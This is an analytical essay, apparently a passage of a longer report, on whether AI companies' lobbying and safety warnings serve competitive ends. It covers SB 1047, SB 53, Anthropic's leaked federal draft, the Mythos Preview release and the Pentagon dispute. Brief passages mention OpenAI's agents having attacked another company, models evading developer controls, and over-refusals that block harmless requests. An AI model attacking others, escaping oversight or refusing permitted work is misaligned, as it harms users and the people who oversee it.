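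This proposal fits the raising-rivals'-costs account much better than SB 53 or the Massachusetts bill, whose costs are too small to drive out the other leading developers. It could raise costs especially for OpenAI, Google and Meta, through long delays rather than paperwork. It is also risky for Anthropic, because a government agency would decide which safety work was good enough and might prefer a competitor's. If Anthropic had the most capable model, it would also reach each threshold first and have to satisfy an agency that had never judged such a model.

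## Does their private lobbying match their public statements?

Their private lobbying only partly matches their public statements. In 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that was weaker in several ways than the framework it had published in June. Its work on state bills fits its public position better, though much of the evidence comes from Amodei himself. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders sounded much keener on regulation than the company had in its papers to European officials the year before. Google and Meta often opposed rules openly as well as through trade associations, so their public and private positions differed less.

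Outsiders learn about private lobbying when a document leaks, a freedom-of-information request succeeds or someone involved talks. The known cases are therefore probably more embarrassing than the lobbying that stays private.

### OpenAI in Brussels

In May 2023 Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to create an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for the most capable AI models. A month later, in TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), Billy Perrigo reported on documents the magazine had obtained from the European Commission, including a seven-page white paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022.

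The EU was then drafting its AI Act, which puts heavy duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Some drafts would have treated general-purpose systems as high-risk too, because customers could use them for those purposes. OpenAI objected that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". On this view, a company that built a hiring tool on GPT-3 would carry most of the duties, rather than OpenAI. Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments. OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have covered systems whose output people could mistake for human work. It thought requiring disclosure that AI had produced the material would be enough.

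OpenAI got the main thing it asked for. The final Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't class a model as high-risk merely because it has many uses. But it does require developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained none of these duties, so OpenAI faced more regulation than the EU first planned and less than some drafts would have imposed. It's hard to say how much OpenAI's paper mattered, since larger companies and later the French and German governments also wanted lighter rules for these models.

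OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman's testimony and could have changed its mind in between, which weakens the charge of hypocrisy a little. But Altman was still unhappy with the EU's AI Act in late May 2023, when he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply. He withdrew the threat within days.

His public proposal was also narrower than it sounded. OpenAI wrote that month that existing systems carried risks comparable to those of other internet technologies, and reserved its strict controls for much more powerful future ones. Supporting strict rules for future models and light ones for GPT-3 is consistent, but it is also what a company would do if it wanted credit for supporting regulation without having to follow strict rules soon. Like the agrochemical companies, OpenAI was asking for the strictest rules on products that weren't earning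 it money.

### Anthropic's changes to SB 1047

Anthropic made its main requests on SB 1047 in a July 2024 letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. It objected most to letting California punish a company for poor precautions before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, and wanted the bill to focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". Wiener amended the bill in August and said he had accepted many, but not all, of Anthropic's proposals.

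| What Anthropic asked for | What the final bill did |
|---|---|
| Much less enforcement before a disaster | Limited fines to actual harm or an imminent threat, but let the attorney general ask a court to stop dangerous conduct |
| No new Frontier Model Division to oversee developers | Dropped the division and gave some of its work to a board in an existing agency |
| Courts to consider the quality of a company's safety plan after a disaster | Included this |
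| No duty on cloud providers to identify customers who buy huge amounts of computing | Kept the duty |
| Whistleblower protection only for reports of false statements or breaches of the safety plan | Also protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of severe harm |

One reading is that Anthropic weakened the bill. The state lost most of its power to fine a careless developer before an accident, and liability afterward is a poor substitute when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion and runs a 1% risk of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm to the public is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $200 million. A company that feared such a disaster had good reason to want the state to act early.

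The other reading is that Anthropic tried to save SB 1047. Amodei gave this account in December 2026, in a post that 凤凰网 reported in Chinese. He said he had thought a veto almost certain unless at least one large AI company supported the bill or stayed neutral, and that the large companies hated it far more than they hated most legislation. He said he wrote several alternative designs for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, wrote most of the letter requesting amendments, and called the governor to repeat Anthropic's position.

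Anthropic's behavior after the amendments supports Amodei's account. A company that only wanted to damage the bill could have taken the concessions and kept opposing it, as others did. Anthropic instead told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. But it added that it was "not certain of this" and that parts of the bill still seemed concerning, which was little help to a governor looking for reasons to sign. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) describes Anthropic as having publicly opposed SB 1047. Given these reservations, the mistake is understandable, but Anthropic's registered position was "support if amended".

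Both readings can be true. The changes reduced Anthropic's legal risk whether or not they improved the bill's chances, and the governor vetoed the bill anyway. By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for some of what it had helped to remove, including an agency for frontier AI and penalties that don't depend on a disaster. Amodei explains this by saying the risks have become clearer. If so, the changes Anthropic supported in 2024 would have left California with less protection than the company now considers necessary.

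### OpenAI's letter on SB 53

In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. Lehane asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed the EU code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already done both, so it would have counted as compliant immediately.

The proposal had some merit, because the EU code is more demanding than SB 53 in places and reporting the same information twice adds little safety. But California could not have enforced commitments made to the EU or the federal government, and the federal agreements were voluntary.

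Critics objected more to the letter's accuracy. Lehane warned that state rules could burden small companies and drive them out of California, although the main duties in SB 53 fell on developers training models at a scale no ordinary start-up could afford. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, called the letter "filled with misleading garbage about SB 53 and AI policy generally". The letter didn't name the bill, so OpenAI could say it was about state regulation in general, but a governor about to receive SB 53 would naturally have read the letter as advice on that bill.

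OpenAI published the letter, and the letter's argument for uniform rules matched the company's existing public statements. It is therefore weak evidence of a secret agenda, though it is better evidence that a company can mislead people openly.

OpenAI came closer to private pressure that August, when it subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which supported SB 53. Calvin said OpenAI demanded his private messages about the bill, including those to legislators and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI replied that the subpoena was part of its lawsuit with Musk, because Encode had backed Musk in court and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group. That could explain an interest in Encode's donors, but it is a much weaker explanation for why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state bill.

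### Google, Meta and their trade associations

Google has also praised regulation in general while resisting particular rules. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in the Financial Times in May 2023 that AI was too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well. Insisting that AI be regulated well leaves room to oppose almost any bill, and Google has often opposed bills, both in its own name and through trade associations.

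The associations overlap a good deal. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed New York's RAISE Act, as did Tech:NYC, which represents Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and the AI Alliance, which represents Meta. TechNet and INCOMPAS joined the CCIA in supporting federal preemption of state AI laws. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta also worked for preemption directly.

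An association's lobbying matters most where a member company says something milder in its own name. Meta mildly praised SB 53 after it passed, although an association it belonged to had opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. Meta may have disagreed with the association, or it may have let the association take the unpopular position. An association's letter doesn't show which, because members argue about their common position in private and some care much more than others.

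Neither company seems to call publicly for strict law while privately favoring deregulation. Both openly supported preemption, and Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own super PACs in 2025. Consistency is easy for a company that makes few public demands for regulation, and it isn't evidence of how good the company's policies are.

### What interviews and news reports can add

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over information.

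The experts mostly feared that capture would leave the country with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that pursued some goals at the expense of others. Sacks accuses Anthropic of nearly the opposite, using strict rules to shut out competitors. His accusation could overlap with the fear of lopsided regulation if a company persuaded lawmakers to concentrate on distant catastrophes and ignore problems with the products it already sold. But lobbying for most of the outcomes the experts feared would look like OpenAI's white paper rather than a campaign for heavy regulation.

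Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2026) instead identified 27 mechanisms of influence in 100 news articles. Legislators can use the list to learn what to look for, but not to judge how common each mechanism is, because reporters cover only the lobbying they discover and consider newsworthy. The interviews have a similar limit, because a channel that 15 experts mention is well known but may not change the most laws.

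Neither study can show why a company uses a channel. Amodei's work on SB 1047 would count as direct advocacy whether he wanted to save the bill or gut it. Even an expert or reporter who sees the amendments has to infer his motive.

### Anthropic's leaked federal bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill on frontier AI that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives a detailed summary of Politico's story. Under the draft, blocking a dangerous model would work like this:

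1. An outside evaluator registers with the Commerce Department and periodically examines the company and its frontier models.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, it has 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department.
3. The department can then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

The department could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

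An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) had published in June. The table compares the bill with the framework and adds the principles from the essay Amodei published six weeks after the leak.

| Subject | June framework | Leaked draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding state law | Only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Federal law should be mainly a floor |
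| Grounds for blocking | A significant risk of catastrophe, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | An imminent risk above the threshold | Dangers found by testing, including before release |
| Who can block | An agency, or a court at an agency's request | A court at the Commerce Department's request | The government |
| Evaluators | Published standards, possibly licenses, and protection from conflicts of interest | Evaluators certify themselves, and developers may pay them | Government agencies or licensed firms, plus evaluators embedded in companies |
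| Speed of development | No limit | No limit | A speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing across the industry |
| Lawsuits | Compliance gives no immunity | Keeps ordinary state liability law | Compliance gives no protection |

The draft matches the framework on lawsuits, safety frameworks, model reports and whistleblower protection. Sending the question to a court was also consistent with the framework. Amodei had compared his preferred regulator to the Federal Aviation Administration, but the framework was more tentative. It offered lawmakers several ways to block a model, including lawsuits, and said they could start with a lighter one.

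The threshold was a bigger change than it looked. Anthropic took the figures of 50 people and $1 billion from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a company must assess and disclose. The draft used them to decide when the government could stop a model, and also required the risk to be imminent. The June framework's definition of catastrophic risk had required only a "foreseeable and material risk." If evaluators found a 5% chance that a model would help somebody kill 10,000 people within two years, the expected toll would be 500 deaths, ten times the figure in the threshold, but a judge could reasonably decide that the danger wasn't imminent.

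*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the judge would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin, who had clashed with OpenAI over SB 53, pointed out that the draft contained no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

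The draft's rules for evaluators departed most clearly from the framework. In June Anthropic had warned about "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose the least demanding evaluator, and suggested rating evaluators and assigning them at random to prevent it. The draft set no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. As in the Massachusetts bill, developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

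On state law, the draft resembled the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both would have overridden frontier AI laws such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, while sparing laws on matters like child safety. Anthropic's draft went further and would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Critics thought the federal rules it would have created in exchange were weaker than FRONTIER's, which included licensing for evaluators. The draft also did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules later. Under the June framework, an agency would have reviewed every year which developers were covered, and possibly updated other rules.

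Hashim thought business interests had won overall, but considered the draft better than FRONTIER on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. These improvements make it harder to explain the whole text as an attempt to avoid regulation. But Anthropic had asked for terms that favored developers in the provisions on blocking, evaluators and state power, which decide what happens when a company and a regulator disagree.

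### Anthropic's explanations

The leaked draft angered many people who usually support Anthropic's policies. Calvin said it made him "viscerally angry". Within days, Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state law, which it called "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the fullest early defense of the draft, by Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs. Cimino said congressional offices had wanted to see what the framework might look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't contain everything Anthropic hoped to pass. He said Amodei's ideas on pacing, for instance, were too new for staff to have put into legal language. He also said some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing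 a bill that didn't limit regulation by either the states or the federal government. He promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

Mowshowitz accepted that a company circulating a bill asks for less than it ideally wants. But he thought Anthropic's offering this text as a template was a very bad sign, because it suggested the company would be fairly content with a compromise he found unacceptable. He thought the government should be able to block a model first and argue in court afterward, because some AI accidents couldn't be undone. The June framework had listed temporary blocks before a court ruling as an option for imminent risks.

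Anthropic had a particular reason to fear quick government action. Over the summer, officials had used export controls to shut off two of its models after a series of hurried phone calls. According to Politico, the draft prohibited any other federal "department, agency, or officer" from suspending a model. That is hard to reconcile with Cimino's statement that the draft didn't replace national security powers or export controls. If the broader reading is correct, the draft would have protected Anthropic from another such shutdown. It would have protected OpenAI too, so this is better evidence of self-defense than of a plan to hurt competitors.

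In December, Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about legislation but that it was time to judge the company by its actions. Amodei's long post was a reply to him. 凤凰网 reports that he accepted responsibility for two mistakes: his team had packaged the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and the preemption clause was too broad. He said he hadn't read the draft because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a law. For a real bill, he said, he would have read every word twice, spent weeks talking to members of Congress and probably published the text. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic's position on regulation hadn't changed.

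Amodei hadn't read the draft, which makes it less likely that he personally planned to ask for weaker rules in private. That is a poor defense of the company, because members of Congress were reading the text as Anthropic's advice and the spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." Compromise with a Republican Congress and lawyers' ordinary habit of protecting their employer are a more plausible explanation for the weaker rules than careless drafting alone. If the staff had simply made mistakes in translating the framework, some of the mistakes on blocking and evaluators should have made the rules stricter than Anthropic intended, and the critics found none that did.

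Philip Morris kept its demand for protection from state law out of its policy paper, whereas Anthropic published a strict test for preemption in June, so critics could compare the draft with that test as soon as it leaked. They could also compare the draft with the November essay, which is stricter than both earlier documents, but the essay came after the backlash and may partly be a response to it.

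But Amodei says in his post that Anthropic also worked privately for laws stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key role in passing the country's strongest law, in Illinois. The company's public support for the Massachusetts amendment is consistent with this. So is what it told investors, who would presumably prefer to hear that regulation would be good for business. In the registration statement for its share sale, quoted by Lansing, Anthropic warns that rules it has advocated could "slow our growth relative to competitors". Companies list nearly every imaginable risk in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast. Still, Anthropic told investors much the same thing about its aims as it told legislators.

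Anthropic's state campaigns also conflict with its federal draft, which would have overridden the Illinois law that Amodei was proud of. Anthropic may have been willing to give up state laws for a national one, which its framework allowed if the national law was strong enough, but its draft was too weak to meet that condition.

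## Do warnings about AI risk work as advertising?

Warnings about AI can advertise the company that issues them, but there is little evidence that they explain much of Anthropic's success. Those who see the warnings as marketing argue that calling a model dangerous also tells buyers it is powerful, and that looking careful may attract customers, recruits and investors who would otherwise choose a competitor.

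According to Quanta Magazine (2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's training and failures, included a frightening story about the model but left out the human prompts and interventions behind it. Commentators such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari then repeated the story. Quanta suggests that companies volunteer such accounts because they are "the best advertising money can't buy".

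David Sacks similarly accuses Anthropic of timing alarming findings to its product launches. The timing alone is weak evidence, because developers test a model shortly before releasing it, and SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish a report with each new model. A sincere company's findings would therefore appear on the same day. The content of the findings is more useful evidence, because a finding that a model can break into secure systems makes the model look impressive, while a finding that it misleads its users does not.

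### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. It did not make the model generally available, but gave selected organizations access and up to $100 million in usage credits to secure their software. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called this fear-based marketing, though he accepted that some safety concerns were legitimate (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). OpenAI was itself reportedly planning to release a cybersecurity system to a small group of partners first (Fortune, 2026).

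The restricted release also made the warning hard to check. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a skeptic who complained that "you can't evaluate it yourself". The British government's AI Security Institute was able to test the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, in a field that was already advancing quickly.

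Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence in June 2026. A hacker has to find a flaw in software and then build an exploit, a way of using the flaw to make the software misbehave. The paper looked for a jump in each skill.

On an index combining about fifteen exploit benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some skeptics had thought the two models were equal because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

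The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search had probably risen sharply too. If organizations had tripled their searching and found flaws at the same rate, the count would have risen by 200% without any improvement in the models. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

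The review makes it hard to argue that Anthropic invented the danger, but an accurate warning can still be good advertising. As advertising, withholding the product from most buyers may have cost Anthropic less than it seemed. Shortly before the announcement, *How did Anthropic do it?*, an analysis by the business payments company Ramp, reported that Anthropic was already turning away revenue because it lacked the computing power to serve its customers.

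### Safetywashing

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview's hacking ability as a danger. A company can also present greater ability as greater safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use their title for the practice of passing off ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. Their check has three steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on tests of general ability, such as reasoning and mathematics. The main analysis used 12 tests and 26 chat models.
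2. Combine each model's scores into one capability score, using the weights that capture the most variation among the models. The combined score captured 70.8% of it.
3. Rank the models by capability and again by the safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the rankings.

If no models tie, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*³ − *n*), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 on safety. The correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9, so the safety benchmark mostly measures capability.

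Two common measures of alignment were highly correlated with general capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a test of 80 conversation questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. A developer could therefore raise either score by training a larger model and advertise the result as safety. The models in the study are old, but buyers and regulators can repeat the check on new ones. A low correlation shows that a safety benchmark measures something other than general ability, but not that the benchmark is good.

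### Will customers pay for safety?

Some surveys and experiments suggest that customers value caution, at least when it protects them personally. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) gave participants six choices between two hypothetical subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans varied at random in price and three privacy features, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected choices. Participants valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46, and keeping their data out of training at $2.97. Price was the main reason for 38% of choices.

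Protection from a catastrophe is harder to sell than privacy, which goes to the customer who pays for it. A lower risk of catastrophe benefits everyone, including people who buy from a careless company, so even a worried customer has little reason to pay extra for it.

Trust seems to matter too. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports three studies in which a label certifying an AI system as trustworthy increased people's trust in the system and their intention to use it. But people who intend to use a product may not buy it, and a certificate may persuade them more than a company's description of itself. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents, a one-unit increase in trust in AI was associated with 1.52 times the odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee, but trust did not predict how much people would pay. The correlation with willingness to pay may not be causal,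 because people who already like AI may both trust it more and be more willing to pay for it.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked paying Claude and ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% of each group said they would keep their plan, while 22% of Claude's subscribers and 20% of ChatGPT's said they would switch to a competitor. If a safety brand made customers loyal, Claude's subscribers should have been more willing to pay the higher price. However, the survey covered only 18 Claude subscribers and 69 ChatGPT subscribers, so it could have missed a real difference.

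### What happened to sales

The clearest commercial reward came in late February 2026, when Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to loosen its safeguards and OpenAI made its own deal. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports, using data from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower, that Claude's daily US downloads rose by 37% on February 27 and another 51% the next day, roughly doubling in two days. Google's Gemini, which was not part of the dispute, gained 9% over the same period. American users removed ChatGPT at almost four times the previous day's rate.

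The sudden change and the smaller rise for Gemini make it likely that the dispute caused much of the jump. But Claude had already climbed about 100 places in Apple's US app ranking during the month before February 22. ChatGPT's mobile audience was also still 60 times as large. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) described the long-term effect on Anthropic's business as unclear. Users were also responding to a refusal over military use, not to a warning about catastrophe or support for a bill.

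Business customers matter more to Anthropic. The Ramp AI Index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a business as a customer if it made a payment during the month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). These businesses are not a random sample of American companies.

| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Anthropic's gain that month, in percentage points | Businesses paying OpenAI |
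|---|---|---|---|
| February | 24.4% | 4.9 | about 35% |
| March | 30.6% | 6.3 | 35.2% |
| April | 34.4% | 3.8 | 32.3% |
| August | 43.8% | 0.3 | 39.8% |
| October | 44.8% | 1.1 | 40.6% |

Anthropic gained 4.9 points in February, before the Pentagon dispute could have had much effect on that month's payments. The gain in March was only 1.4 points larger. Growth slowed in April, the month of the Mythos announcement, although it might have slowed more without the announcement.

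Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, thinks Anthropic's brand helped it win customers. He wrote in March that Anthropic was winning about 70% of first-time buyers who chose between it and OpenAI, although he considered their coding products roughly comparable and OpenAI's was cheaper. He suggested that Claude had become "cool", partly because of the contrast between the two companies over the Pentagon. He offered this as a conjecture and had no test to distinguish it from other explanations, such as Anthropic's early popularity with engineers.

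Other figures suggest that customers care more about the product than about the company behind it. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of the businesses that paid Anthropic or OpenAI paid both. Musk's SpaceXAI, which makes Grok and doesn't sell itself mainly on safety, gained 2.2 points in October, twice as much as Anthropic.

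Demand for Anthropic's strongest models has also been weaker than the warnings might lead one to expect. Fable 5 belongs to the same class as Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards for general use. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* describes Fable 5's adoption as "mediocre" and finds businesses moving toward cheaper models. Most of them did not pay for the most powerful model, despite its reputation for dangerous power.

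### Recruits and investors

Anthropic attracts and keeps staff unusually well. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports a Zeki Data analysis of 20,900 technical staff at ten companies. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta.

Fast growth inflates this ratio. Suppose three companies each start a year with 100 technical staff and lose 10 of them. The table applies Zeki's estimated growth rates for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

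| Yearly growth in technical staff | Hires needed | Hires for each departure |
|---|---|---|
| 152%, as at Anthropic | 162 | 16.2 |
| 97%, as at OpenAI | 107 | 10.7 |
| 27%, as at Google DeepMind | 37 | 3.7 |

The companies in this example keep their staff equally well, but their ratios differ by more than a factor of four, so retention rates are a better measure. Fortune (2025) reports figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire showing that, of employees hired over the previous two years, Anthropic had kept 80%, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Anthropic's lead over DeepMind was small, and DeepMind belongs to a company without a safety brand. Yet engineers were almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as to go the other way.

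Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of competitors' cash offers, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Safety wasn't among the reasons in her summary. It probably matters more to safety researchers, but they are a small part of the staff in these figures.

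The effect of AI risk warnings on investors is even harder to separate from ordinary business reasons for investing. People who bought Anthropic's shares in November got a stake in a fast-growing company along with its reputation, so the size of the share sale doesn't show that they paid extra for safety.

### What a safety brand can cost

Safeguards make a product worse when they block harmless requests. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), an experiment with 480 participants, found that people disliked flat refusals whether or not their purpose was innocent. Giving general information without usable details roughly halved the negative reactions. A careful company can reduce the annoyance this way, but a customer who needs the withheld details may still go elsewhere.

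Warnings may also encourage governments to restrict the company that issues them. In June 2026, Anthropic was fighting export controls that barred foreign nationals from using its models, while OpenAI released an updated cybersecurity model that slightly outscored Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one benchmark. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found it hard to explain why the two companies were treated differently. Officials may have taken Anthropic's warnings literally, or its poor relations with the White House may have mattered more. Either way, Anthropic lost sales that OpenAI could still make.

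Fear can also spread to the whole industry. The attack on Hugging Face is a more obvious cause of the public's worry about AI companies than any company's marketing, but the companies' warnings make it harder to reassure people. Because the resulting distrust also hurts competitors, a company that gains customers from a frightening announcement suffers only part of the harm, and it could profit even if the industry as a whole ends up worse off.

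### How much of the brand depends on supporting regulation?

Anthropic's support for regulation probably adds little to the brand's value to customers. Businesses buy Claude largely for programming, and many also pay OpenAI, so an unreliable product would be a more immediate threat than a change in the company's position on regulation. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* listed frequent outages and the cost of Anthropic's models among the dangers to its lead. The surge in app downloads followed a public refusal that was easy to understand, whereas few subscribers are likely to know the company's position on a state audit bill.

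Anthropic's leaked federal bill angered many of its usual allies in mid-October 2026, but the share of businesses paying the company rose by more that month than it had in August. Customers did not leave in large numbers, though this is a rough test, and two weeks is too short to rule out a delayed reaction.

Support for regulation is probably worth more in recruiting. People who join Anthropic because they fear AI are likely to follow its lobbying closely, and losing even a few senior researchers could be expensive. This gives the company a commercial reason to keep asking for rules in general, but a weaker reason to ask for ones as strict as a government veto over new models. A milder position might satisfy most recruits and would put fewer sales at risk.

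## What have these companies given up for their positions, and where have they retreated?

On the public record, Anthropic has risked more for its positions than its competitors have, mainly by refusing the Pentagon's contract terms in February 2026. Most of its other sacrifices were small compared with its revenue. Two days before that refusal, it withdrew its promise to stop developing models it couldn't make safe, which was a large retreat. OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023, opposed state bills in 2024 and 2025, and moved partway back toward its 2023 position in 2026, after its agents had attacked another company.

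### When a sacrifice reveals a motive

A costly signal is an action that reveals a company's motive because a company without that motive would lose more than it gained by taking it. Suppose a policy stance earns a company a reputation worth 50. A strategic company will give up as much as 50 to keep the stance. A sincere company also values the stance for its own sake, say at a further 100, so it will give up as much as 150.

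| Price of the stance | Strategic company | Sincere company | What an observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Keeps it | Keeps it | Nothing |
| 80 | Drops it | Keeps it | Which type the company is |
| 200 | Drops it | Drops it | Nothing |

The last row matters for judging retreats, because a company that abandons a position when keeping it would cost 200 may have been sincere, while one that abandons it at a cost of 80 was not.

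In practice, outsiders don't know what the reputation is worth. If it were worth 90 instead of 50, a strategic company would also give up 80. Critics of Anthropic usually accept that it gave something up but argue that it got more back.

Companies also have to choose before they know how much they will lose. A one-in-four chance of losing 320 is an expected loss of 80, and accepting that risk is just as informative if the loss never happens.

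### The Pentagon dispute

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and the department and Anthropic were soon in dispute.

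| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the new term |
| February 26 | Anthropic refused |
| February 27 | Anthropic lost the contract, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk |
| March 26 | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation |
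| April 8 | An appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under another law |
| August 27 | Lin made her order permanent |
| September 25 | The Washington court upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case |

The designation ended a contract and also required defense contractors to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's models in their Pentagon work, as Fortune (2026) explained. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) described the power behind the designation as one the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries.

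The two courts disagreed about whether the government had a real security reason. Lin found that the government acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing it, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority in Washington thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Lin still left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On November 20, when the full court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would.

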